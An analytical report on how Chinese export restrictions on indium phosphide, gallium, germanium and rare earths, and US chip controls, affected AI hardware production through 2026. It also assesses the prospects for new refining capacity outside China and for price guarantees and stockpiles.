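Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls have worked, because total computing power is what matters and Huawei cannot make enough chips to catch up. IFP adds that Huawei's production will fall well short of Chinese demand in any case, so American chips would add to China's total without replacing many Chinese ones. The 2026 figures fit this argument well, because Huawei's output was limited by memory rather than by a lack of customers.

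Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as a single policy. Restrictions on AI chips gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have lost to Nvidia, and probably sped up China's chip industry, particularly its software. But restrictions on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited how many of those customers Huawei could supply, and so far they have had a larger effect on how much computing power the industry can produce.

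The effect of the controls will be easier to judge over the next two years than over the last four, because Huawei will have used up its foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's central estimate is that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, not much more than in 2026. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030, which would still be less than a fifth of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

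## Have materials restrictions slowed AI hardware production outside China?

Chinese licensing delays cut the supply of indium phosphide wafers in 2025 and early 2026, and some companies that make lasers for AI data centres struggled to get enough. This is the clearest case of lost output, but it probably had little effect on how much computing power AI developers had, because memory, packaging capacity and electricity were also scarce. For gallium, tungsten and yttrium, there is good evidence of high prices or tight supply but little evidence of lost AI hardware production.

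### When does a shortage limit AI capacity?

A high price for a material is weak evidence that AI hardware production has slowed. The price of a six-inch indium phosphide wafer rose 250 percent to $5,000 after China's controls began, according to *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026). But such a wafer has room for about 80,000 lasers measuring 0.3 by 0.7 millimetres. Even if only one in ten worked, the wafer would account for about 60 cents of the cost of each working laser, and the transceivers that use these lasers sell for hundreds of dollars.

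Even when a wafer is never produced, AI capacity may not fall, because a cluster needs several inputs and the scarcest one limits how many clusters companies can build. Suppose companies have enough memory for 80 clusters, electricity for 85, lasers for 90 and processors for 100. They can build 80. If permit delays cut the laser supply to 82 clusters' worth, laser makers lose sales and prices rise, but companies can still build 80 clusters. The delays reduce AI capacity only if the laser supply falls below 80 clusters' worth.

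Evidence that a materials restriction had become a binding limit would be a manufacturer that shipped less AI hardware than planned because it lacked the material, and accelerators or powered buildings that stood idle as a result. The best confirmation would be a jump in working AI hardware soon after China granted more permits, with little else changing.

### Indium phosphide permits

AXT, which makes most of its indium phosphide wafers in China, is the world's second-largest producer. From February 2025 it needed a Chinese permit for every foreign order, and it received the first only in late June, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026). Its sales of the material then rose and fell with the permits:

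| Quarter | Indium phosphide sales | Main limit on sales |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | $9.1 million | Controls not yet in force |
| April–June 2025 | $3.6 million | No permits until late June |
| July–September 2025 | $13.1 million | Permits |
| October–December 2025 | $8.0 million | Permits |
| January–March 2026 | $13.6 million | Permits |
| April–June 2026 | $30.7 million | Permits at first, then increasingly capacity |
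| July–September 2026 | $54.3 million | Capacity |

Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q3 revenue far exceeds guidance* (2025) reports that AXT's total revenue beat its forecast by at least $7 million when MOFCOM issued the first export permits. The next quarter, revenue fell at least $4 million short of forecast, mainly because MOFCOM issued fewer permits than AXT expected.

AXT sold $8 million of indium phosphide wafers that quarter but could presumably have made about $17.5 million worth, because it planned to double its capacity to about $35 million a quarter by the end of 2026. If AXT had about 36 percent of world capacity, as Global Semi Research's figures suggest, the difference was nearly a fifth of what the world could make. That is an upper estimate, since AXT may not have been able to run its factory at full capacity.

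Some of these sales were only delayed. AXT sold $16.7 million of indium phosphide from April to September 2025, only 8 percent less than it would have sold in two quarters at its rate before the controls. But demand had grown. AXT's unfilled orders more than doubled to $49 million by the autumn of 2025 and then passed $60 million.

The delays also affected AXT's customers. Konrad Wang, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told Chen and Mo that the delays had disrupted wafer supplies to the Taiwanese companies VPEC and LandMark. The American laser maker Coherent warned of a shortage in May 2026, and its chief executive travelled to Beijing with Trump's delegation partly to raise the permit delays. Japan's Sumitomo Electric said the controls had not affected its production.

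These companies still grew quickly. LandMark signed a long-term supply contract with Sumitomo in April and had record monthly revenue in June (Han, 2026, *LandMark Optoelectronics posts record revenue in June, expands for post-2028 growth*). Coherent's revenue rose 34 percent in the year to the quarter that ended in June (李, *光通信巨头Coherent业绩与指引全面超预期*), and in November the company reported 79 percent growth in its data-centre revenue (Caixin, 2026, *Coherent数据中心业务营收增79% 预计光模块需求持续增长*). They might have grown faster with more wafers, but a severe shortage of lasers should have been more visible in these results.

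China's own laser makers may have filled part of the gap. They can buy AXT's wafers without a permit, and China accounted for over half of AXT's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Chen and Mo, points out that China can slow exports of upstream materials without blocking finished optical products. A Chinese company can therefore make lasers from a wafer produced in Beijing and sell them abroad inside a transceiver. This hurts American laser makers but still supplies data centres with optical links.

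### What happened when China granted more permits?

China began approving a new batch of indium phosphide (InP) exports in late May 2026, but suppliers said the relief was limited (Han, 2026, *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*). In August, *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) described a severe shortage even though China had eased some controls.

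By the autumn, permits were no longer AXT's main problem. CFi.CN's *AXT磷化铟爆发式增长 光互连核心供应商地位夯实* (2026) reports that the company already had most of the permits it needed for about $90 million of sales in the last quarter of 2026, but customers generally had to wait more than nine months for delivery. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* reports that AXT had doubled its capacity by August but was still rationing wafers among all its customers, including those in China. In late November, Uko's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (2026) attributed the continuing shortage to demand from AI.

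Higher prices account for part of AXT's growth, but probably not all of it. Its indium phosphide revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was six times what it was in the last quarter before the controls. Even if all its prices had risen by 250 percent, as six-inch wafer prices did, it would still have sold about 70 percent more material.

A shutdown in Japan also contributed to the shortage because the market had little spare supply. A Japanese wafer supplier closed for nearly three weeks around the Golden Week holiday in spring 2026, which limited production at IntelliEPI, a company that grows semiconductor layers on wafers (Liu, 2026, *IntelliEPI says Japan substrate outage hit 2Q26 revenue*).

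Indium phosphide therefore meets part of the test for a binding limit. China's permit requirement clearly limited AXT's exports and probably slowed some laser makers. But there is no good public evidence that many accelerators stood idle for lack of lasers, and the shortage continued after the permits arrived.

### Power devices, tungsten gas and chipmaking tools

Gallium nitride power devices need very little gallium. At the record price of April 2026, the gallium in a 200-millimetre wafer's active layer cost about $1.50, or about $15 if the factory wasted nine-tenths of its gallium. Makers of these devices can therefore outbid most other buyers, as long as gallium is available to buy.

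Investment in the industry also shows little sign of a crippling shortage. Aixtron, a German company that makes machines for growing gallium nitride and indium phosphide layers, received €275 million in orders in the third quarter of 2026, up 122 percent from a year earlier. Power electronics made up about 24 percent of its equipment orders, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Aixtron reports strong increase in orders*. That category includes silicon carbide as well as gallium nitride, so the figure is only weak evidence that gallium nitride makers expect to get enough gallium.

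Tungsten gas is harder to assess because there is little public information about how much of it suppliers and chipmakers hold. A serious shortage should reduce output across the chip industry, including phone and computer processors as well as AI chips. AI chip production grew rapidly in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that the leading factories had enough gas, though they may have had little in reserve.

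Yttrium is a bigger concern than magnets for chipmaking tools. Stratfor reported that some semiconductor companies were short of yttrium or scandium by February 2026, but that does not show how many chips they failed to make. High yttrium prices alone are unlikely to have stopped production, because the coatings in the tools need so little of it.

Toolmakers in Europe and Japan probably found magnets easier to get, at least until China's exports to Japan fell in the summer of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* also reports delays to germanium and quartz exports to Taiwan. Slower deliveries would be a warning sign, but factories with stocks can keep running despite the delays.

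### The Geological Survey's $3.4 billion estimate

In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete halt to China's gallium and germanium exports would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion over a year. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar et al., 2024) describes the two-stage model behind this estimate.

In the first stage, the model calculates how far the price must rise outside China for supply to match demand again:

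*n* = *r*^(εS) − *r*^(εD)

Here *n* is the share of supply that the ban removes after companies use their stocks, and *r* is the new price divided by the old one. The two exponents, called elasticities, measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price. For gallium, a 1 percent price rise increases supply by about 0.40 percent and reduces demand by about 0.53 percent.

In the model, gallium would cost about 2.6 times as much, and buyers outside China would have 39.5 percent less of it. The equation implies that producers outside China would respond to that price by raising their output by about 46 percent of the region's previous consumption. That is a demanding assumption because it requires idle plants to restart within a year.

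The second stage follows the shortage through 405 American industries. The model calculates the pattern of production and sales that uses no more metal than is available and differs least from the pattern before the ban. It also allows for industries in which only some products contain the metal. If a tenth of an industry's output uses gallium, the industry can stop using gallium by cutting output by a tenth.

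In the model, the gallium shortage would cause a loss of $3.1 billion and the germanium shortage a loss of $0.4 billion. The combined loss is slightly less than the sum because both shortages would hurt some of the same industries. Under different assumptions, the combined loss ranges from $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion.

Higher metal prices account for only about 6 percent of the gallium loss. Nearly all the rest comes from products that companies do not make, and chipmakers bear almost half the total loss. This supports looking for lost output, rather than relying on prices, to judge whether the restrictions have slowed production.

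The model has two important gaps for AI. It groups all chips into one industry, so it cannot be used to tell whether AI suppliers would outbid other chipmakers for gallium. It also leaves out foreign products that contain the metals, so it would not count the loss if a factory in Taiwan could not finish a server for an American data centre because it lacked a power device.

#### Comparing the forecast with events

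China never completely stopped its exports to every country, so events do not provide a clean test of the model. The comparison is still useful because exports of some forms of both metals fell very sharply:

| Measure | Forecast for a full ban | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium price outside China | Up about 160% | Up over 200% from January 2025 to April 2026, after earlier increases |
| Germanium price outside China | Up 26% | Up nearly 90% in Europe in the year to the end of 2024 |
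| Gallium available to American companies | Down 39.5% | Reported metal use steady; imports of gallium arsenide wafers down 28% in 2025 |
| American GDP | Down $3.4 billion | No reliable measurement |

The model underestimated the price increases. Figures in Compound Semiconductor's *The quiet war beneath our electronic chips* (2026) show that most of the rise in germanium's price came before China's near-ban on exports to the United States. The model probably underestimated the rise in gallium's price because idle plants did not restart on the scale it assumed. China still made 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025. Hart and Funaiole suggest that companies may also have bought extra gallium in case the shortage got worse, and the model does not allow for a rise in demand during the ban.

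Its forecast for American output is much harder to check because the gallium loss would equal only about 0.013 percent of GDP, too little to see in national statistics. The fall in wafer imports is consistent with the forecast, but weaker demand for phones or the use of existing stocks could also explain it.

Even the high estimate of $9.0 billion is about 2 percent of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025. A loss of that size could ruin smaller manufacturers without noticeably slowing data centre construction.

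### What else held back AI hardware?

AI hardware production grew rapidly while these shortages were at their worst. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to late October 2026 was about twice that of a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output alone would provide more computing power than all the AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025.

Materials restrictions could still have slowed this growth, since companies would have built even more data centres if they could. But the best-documented limits had little to do with Chinese export licences. The main ones in 2025 were shortages of memory and packaging capacity, and chip designers would have had trouble getting enough of either to use more processor dies.

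Electricity was another limit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked enough powered buildings. More lasers would not have helped Microsoft use those chips. Optical links may become a tighter limit as memory and power supplies expand. Konrad Wang already counts indium phosphide among several bottlenecks that together hold back data centres.

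Materials can also become scarce for reasons unrelated to China's rules. Before Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in lithography, according to Compound Semiconductor. Droughts in Taiwan have forced some chip factories to bring in water by truck. In early 2026 Iranian strikes reportedly damaged or destroyed several American missile-defence systems, and Hart and Funaiole note that replacing them will require more gallium. Gallium prices can therefore rise because of new military demand as well as Chinese restrictions.

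### Why stocks and recycling help some buyers more than others

A company's stock lasts longer if some deliveries continue. A 90-day stock lasts 150 days if the company still receives 40 percent of its normal supply. AXT waited about 140 days for its first indium phosphide permit, so a laser maker with 90 days' stock and a Japanese supplier for 40 percent of its wafers could just about have kept working. A similar company that bought only from AXT would have run out about seven weeks before the permit arrived.

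However, approving a second supplier takes 12 to 24 months, according to Compound Semiconductor. It also reports that a 90-day stock of gallium had already proved too small by late 2023, and recommends 180 days. Large AI suppliers can easily afford this, but buying during a shortage leaves less metal for everyone else. Hart and Funaiole make the same point about the US government's $12 billion plan to stockpile minerals.

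Recycling helps germanium users more than gallium users. Some estimates put recycled material at about 30 percent of germanium supply but no more than 10 percent of gallium supply, according to Valverde-Carbonell. Most recycled gallium comes from chip factory waste, so a long drop in new gallium deliveries eventually reduces scrap too. Neo Performance Materials, a North American recycler, said a shortage of scrap was limiting its growth despite strong demand.

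### Who went short?

Much of the documented harm fell on companies outside AI. The magnet shortage closed a Ford factory for a week in May 2025. American buyers of gallium arsenide, many of which make radio or military equipment, waited for permits that did not come. Defence companies can often pay as much as AI companies for a few kilograms of metal, but China's military ban stops them from buying it directly.

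Smaller manufacturers may have the opposite problem of qualifying for a licence but being unable to afford the metal. In the Geological Survey's model, the industries with the largest proportional losses from a gallium ban include makers of photographic equipment, toys and light bulbs. These losses are forecasts, not reported shortages, but they show how a loss that is small for the whole economy can be large for particular businesses.

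Large laser makers protected their supply of indium phosphide by paying in advance. Lumentum paid AXT $43.5 million as the first of two deposits to reserve wafers until the end of 2031. Coherent paid $25.4 million, according to Semiconductor Today, although *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed* (Wang, 2026) gives $22.3 million. Each contract leaves fewer wafers for smaller companies that cannot pay that much in advance, even if China approves all their permits.

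## How quickly can other countries replace Chinese materials?

Other countries probably can't replace much Chinese gallium before 2028, and heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium will take longer. If all the gallium plants announced outside China open on time, they will cover about a third of non-Chinese demand in 2030. New germanium plants could help cover about half. AI companies may have enough gallium sooner than these shares suggest, because they need relatively little and can outbid most other buyers.

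### Why refining is the obstacle

Refineries outside China process large amounts of ore that contains gallium, but most do not recover it. S&P Global's *Gallium Market Report* (2026) estimates that these alumina and zinc refineries could supply more than three times the world's current production if they recovered the gallium. Refineries in Hungary, Kazakhstan and Ukraine once did so but stopped for economic reasons. The report lists only one working producer, at Iijima in Japan, which makes about 5 tonnes a year.

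An alumina refinery dissolves bauxite in hot caustic soda and reuses the liquid many times, so gallium builds up in it. To recover the gallium, the refinery passes some of the liquid through a resin that holds the metal, washes it off with chemicals, and deposits it with an electric current. After construction, the resin is the largest cost. Chinese resins are competitively priced but subject to export controls, so a new plant built to avoid Chinese licensing may still need a licence to buy its resin from China.

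Gallium supply does not simply follow price, because gallium is a small byproduct of alumina refining. Atalco, an alumina producer in Gramercy, Louisiana, expects to make over 1 million tonnes of alumina and up to 50 tonnes of gallium a year, according to Semiconductor Today. That is 20,000 tonnes of alumina for each tonne of gallium. At an assumed $400 a tonne, the alumina would sell for $8 million, while a tonne of gallium at $700 per kilogram would sell for $700,000. Even a high gallium price therefore gives refiners little reason to process more bauxite, and if the alumina business fails, gallium production stops too.

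Germanium, which comes mostly from zinc refining, has the same problem. But zinc refineries can recover gallium and germanium from the same residues and split the costs between the two.

Rare earths occur in the same ore and are so chemically similar that separating them takes many steps. In each step, refiners mix an acidic solution of the metals with an organic liquid that takes up slightly more of one metal than of another. If each step multiplies the ratio of one metal to another by 1.5, it takes 18 steps to get from equal amounts to more than 1,000 to 1. Real plants need hundreds of tanks because the steps are imperfect and each pair of metals needs its own sequence. This difficulty helps explain why China's share of rare earth refining is much larger than its share of mining.

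### Gallium plants outside China

These five projects account for about two-thirds of the new capacity that S&P Global expects by 2030:

| Project | Owner | Planned tonnes a year | Public money | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagerup, Australia | Alcoa, with the Japanese trading house Sojitz and three governments | 100 | $174 million from the United States, plus Australian and Japanese funds | Late 2026, but 2027 is more likely |
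| Gramercy, United States | Atalco | Up to 50 | $400 million, mostly to revive the alumina refinery | Unclear |
| Agios Nikolaos, Greece | METLEN | 50 | €90 million from the European Investment Bank, partly for bauxite and alumina | Third quarter of 2027; full output in 2028 |
| Arvida, Canada | Rio Tinto, with Indium Corporation | 4 at first, then 40 | Up to C$18.95 million for the pilot plant | 2027; full output by 2029 |
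| South Korea | Korea Zinc | 15.5 | Not reported | 2028 |

Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery* reports the American contribution to Wagerup, Kitco (2026) gives the figure for Gramercy, and Industrial Info describes the Korean plant.

S&P Global counts eight projects that would raise capacity outside China from 5 tonnes to 386 tonnes by 2030. Its figures imply that demand outside China will reach about 1,115 tonnes that year. The projects would cover 3 percent of that demand at the end of 2026, 31 percent in 2028 and 35 percent in 2030. The share would rise slowly after 2028 because demand is growing too.

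This comparison makes the shortage look worse than it is. S&P Global counts gallium as demand in the country where the final product is used, so the gallium in a Chinese magnet inside a German car counts as German demand, even though no German factory had to buy the metal. Magnets use 36 percent of the world's gallium, and China makes about 90 percent of the kind that uses it. If chips and other semiconductors keep their current 61 percent share of demand, the planned plants could supply more than half of the gallium that countries outside China need to make them.

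Wagerup alone might produce enough gallium for AI. The IEA's highest estimate implies that data-centre growth in 2030 will need about 93 tonnes worldwide, and Wagerup should make 100, although its owners would not sell it all to AI suppliers.

#### Will the plants open on time?

Hart and Funaiole judged in spring 2026 that the new American-backed gallium projects would probably not reach full capacity before mid-2027 "at best". Even that now looks optimistic. Alcoa (2025) aimed to decide on the Wagerup investment by the end of 2025 and start production in 2026. The final decision came in July 2026, according to Export Finance Australia's *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project* (2026), and crews broke ground in August, according to Semiconductor Today's *Ground broken on Alcoa-Sojitz Gallium Recovery Project in Western Australia*.

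S&P Global still dates Wagerup's first production to the last quarter of 2026, about four months after ground-breaking. Even if the plant produces a small first batch by then, full output would take longer. METLEN is further along, with a pilot line that makes kilogram-sized batches for customers to test, but it doesn't plan to start commercial production until the third quarter of 2027. Most of these plants will more likely reach full capacity in 2028.

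### Germanium and heavy rare earths

Plants outside China can make about 31 tonnes of germanium metal a year, mostly at Umicore's refinery in Belgium. S&P Global's *Germanium Market Report* (2026) forecasts that projects in Canada, the United States and South Korea will add 95 tonnes a year by 2029. The total of 126 tonnes would cover about half of non-Chinese demand in 2030, after allowing for recycling, and would exceed the combined demand of the G7 countries and Australia.

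The two most important projects are at smelters in Trail, Canada, and Clarksville, Tennessee. Teck plans to spend up to C$850 million on its zinc smelter at Trail, including up to C$400 million from a Canadian government fund. Korea Zinc has bought the Clarksville smelter and plans to build a $7.43 billion complex around it. The site has about 620,000 tonnes of old smelting waste that contains germanium, gallium and indium. Korea Zinc plans to start operating the complex in stages from 2029.

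Heavy rare earths are the hardest to replace. Most deposits outside China and neighbouring Myanmar contain mainly light rare earths, so a company that wants dysprosium has to mine and separate large amounts of other metals, some of which are worth very little. At Mountain Pass, MP Materials' mine in California, medium and heavy rare earths make up less than 1.8 percent of the rare earth content, according to AllMind's *West scrambles to fill heavy rare earth gap as China rivalry deepens*.

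MP Materials plans to separate about 200 tonnes of the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium a year. It has a $150 million Pentagon loan to help it do this, and originally aimed to start in 2026. If heat-resistant magnets contain 2 percent of these metals, 200 tonnes would be enough for 10,000 tonnes of magnets. American companies have announced plans to make about 32,000 tonnes of magnets a year, according to S&P Global, though not all of those magnets need heavy rare earths.

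In Australia, Iluka is building a refinery at Eneabba with A$1.65 billion in government loans. It is designed for 17,500 tonnes of rare earths of all kinds and was due to start in 2027. Lynas, another Australian company, began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, becoming the first company in many years to do so commercially outside China. American-backed projects in Africa are further behind, and Skillings reports that none had reached commercial production.

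High prices for heavy rare earths from outside China reflect how scarce they are. At the end of March 2026, S&P Global assessed non-Chinese oxides delivered to North America at $4,900 per kilogram for terbium and $1,200 for dysprosium. Much more refining capacity is in development for light rare earths, with more than 20 projects that could add about 44,000 tonnes outside China by 2030.

### How much can recycling add?

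Recycling already supplies some of the world's germanium, but sources disagree about how much. S&P Global puts recycled germanium metal at about 39 tonnes a year, or 11 percent of the 343 tonnes the world used in 2025, while Valverde-Carbonell reported estimates of around 30 percent. The lower figure may leave out scrap that fibre makers turn back into germanium compounds without making metal.

To add much gallium, recyclers would have to process discarded products as well as factory waste, and each product contains very little of the metal. Metallium, for example, plans to process 2,400 tonnes of electronic waste a year in Texas, according to Argus Media. Even if every tonne contained 100 grams of gallium, the total would be only 240 kilograms a year.

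Old industrial waste could supply more gallium and scandium. ElementUSA has a $29.9 million Pentagon grant for a demonstration plant in Louisiana to test a new way of extracting both metals, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Louisiana Secures ElementUSA’s $850 Million Investment Decision*. The company has yet to show that the process works at commercial scale.

### The 2010 rare earth dispute

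In September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. China denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the captain within days of those reports, but normal shipments did not resume until November.

China mined about 97 percent of the world's rare earths at the time. It had also cut its export quota for all countries by about 40 percent that July, so it is hard to separate the effect of the dispute from that of the quota cut. Prices of several rare earths had risen about tenfold by the summer of 2011, but they lost most of those gains over the next two years as users cut back, companies sold their stockpiles and smugglers got around the quotas.

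Japan responded with subsidies for recycling, substitutes and new mines. In 2011, Sojitz and a Japanese state agency provided $250 million to Lynas in return for long-term supplies. Manufacturers learned to make magnets with less dysprosium. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade. But Japan made much less progress with heavy rare earths, so it was still vulnerable when China restricted exports again in 2026.

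Scholars disagree about whether the restriction worked, partly because they disagree about whether it was a deliberate embargo. Amy King and Shiro Armstrong (2013) argued in *Did China Really Ban Rare Earth Metals Exports to Japan?* that trade data gave little support for one. If there was an embargo, it may have contributed to Japan's quick release of the captain, but so may China's detention of four Japanese citizens and its suspension of high-level contacts.

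Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes (2021), in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, emphasised how companies adjusted to the shortage and limited the damage. On that view, China had less power than its share of production suggested. However, some foreign manufacturers moved production to China to get cheaper materials, so the restrictions may have worked as industrial policy, helping China's magnet industry even if they failed to coerce Japan.

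### Could cheap Chinese exports bankrupt the new producers?

After 2010, the American company Molycorp reopened Mountain Pass when prices were high, borrowed heavily to build a new plant, and went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. Technical problems at the plant also contributed to the bankruptcy. Lynas nearly failed too, and survived partly because its Japanese lenders eased the terms of its loans.

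New gallium plants face a similar risk. S&P Global estimates that they need to sell gallium at $620 to $700 per kilogram to cover all their costs, including a return for investors. Gallium sells for about $300 in China but reached about $2,100 elsewhere in 2026. If China allowed free exports, the foreign price would fall towards the Chinese one. The plants need $420 to $460 per kilogram just to keep running, so at $300 they would lose money on every kilogram even if their owners wrote off the cost of construction.

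A government can reduce this risk by guaranteeing a price. The producer sells at the market price, and the government pays the difference whenever that price is below the guaranteed one. If gallium fell to $300 a kilogram, guaranteeing $700 for all 381 tonnes of planned new capacity would cost about $150 million a year. Guaranteeing $460, enough to keep the plants open, would cost about $60 million.

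The United States already guarantees prices for light rare earths. In July 2025, the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for 10 years. That is well above the $75 to $80 that S&P Global's *NdPr Market Report* (2026) estimates new producers will need in 2028. A high guarantee gives lenders confidence but can keep inefficient plants open. Nick Trickett, an S&P Global analyst, expects "structural oversupply eventually" if every major economy subsidises its own supply.

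Governments can also create demand through regulation. From 1 January 2027, the US will bar its defence contractors from using Chinese rare earth magnets, which should guarantee customers for new magnet makers. But MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026) reports that the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents many of these contractors, says they will still need waivers.

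#### Agreements among allies

Allies can share the cost of new plants and divide the metal the plants produce. The American and Australian governments made the Wagerup gallium project a priority in a 2025 minerals agreement. Under the initial terms, each government would receive gallium in proportion to its investment, according to Project Blue's *US and Australian governments to support gallium development with Alcoa*.

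Agreeing on who should pay higher prices is harder. If the United States alone used tariffs to keep gallium at $700, its chipmakers would pay more than twice as much as rivals in countries that allowed cheap Chinese imports. European companies have already been reluctant to commit to buying METLEN's gallium, although the EU is helping to finance its production. An American technology company has bought about a quarter of the planned output, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026), and a Japanese chemical company has agreed to take up to 16 percent.

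### Project Vault

In February 2026, the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a $12 billion reserve of critical minerals for civilian manufacturers. The US Export-Import Bank is lending up to $10 billion, and private investors are to provide the rest. Manufacturers pay a fee for the right to buy minerals at prices set in advance when supply fails, and commodity traders buy the minerals for the reserve.

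Progress has been slow. In October the chairman of the US critical minerals reserve said it would probably lend up to $1 billion to a first group of more than ten manufacturers, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (2026). The Export-Import Bank's authority expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Project Vault* argues that the reserve has conflicting aims. Filling it quickly requires buying many minerals from China, but supporting new producers requires paying more and waiting longer for non-Chinese supply. The reserve also risks spending too much on metals that are not scarce. A 60-day supply of copper would cost $4.9 billion, about 40 percent of the budget, while the gallium that American companies report using in a year would cost about $40 million even at $2,100 per kilogram.

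For gallium, the difficulty is finding metal to buy. Based on the Geological Survey's market model, a rough estimate is that if the reserve bought a tenth of the gallium available outside China during a shortage, and nobody could produce more, the price would have to rise about 22 percent before other buyers cut their use enough. Some of those buyers would be the manufacturers that the reserve is meant to protect.

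The Aerospace Industries Association has warned of this kind of competition. The Export-Import Bank replied that the reserve would be a "shock absorber for American manufacturers". It could absorb shocks if it bought while supplies were plentiful and sold during shortages. But China's licensing rules require a named end user and end use, which a general reserve may be unable to provide. The reserve might then have to buy gallium already outside China, which would change who holds the metal without adding to the supply.

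### What do the timelines mean for China's bargaining power?

China's power over gallium buyers will probably start to decline in 2028, well before its share of production does. The first few hundred tonnes from other countries will go to the buyers willing to pay most, including AI suppliers and defence companies. China could still hurt makers of cheaper products after that, but those companies have less influence over American chip controls. China's power over buyers of heavy rare earths should last longer.

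Imposing a restriction speeds up this decline. After China restricted gallium in 2023, six companies outside the country announced plans to produce it, according to Project Blue. China cannot fully reverse that response by lifting its controls, because governments have paid for much of the construction and may keep the plants open even at a loss.

Threatening to restrict exports may preserve more bargaining power than restricting them. While Chinese metal is cheap and available, customers have little reason to sign contracts at $700 per kilogram, and lenders must consider that prices may fall before a new plant opens. The two-month extensions of the truce maintain the threat without creating the high prices that encourage new producers. Each extension also gives other countries two more months to build plants and China two more months to work on replacing American chips.

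The evidence for this argument is mixed. Total investment in critical minerals fell by 9 percent in 2025, according to the IEA, even though China's restrictions were most disruptive that year. That total includes metals such as copper and lithium, so it is weak evidence about gallium. In May 2026, during the truce, the Australian company Arafura Rare Earths confirmed that it would go ahead with its government-backed project, although China's magnet exports had recovered by then. Governments that have decided to pay for alternatives may keep doing so even if Chinese supplies return.

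China can also slow its competitors without cutting off metal exports. Besides controlling exports of gallium resins, MOFCOM could let its suspended October 2025 rules take effect. Those rules would require licences for the equipment and technology that foreign companies need to build rare earth refineries.
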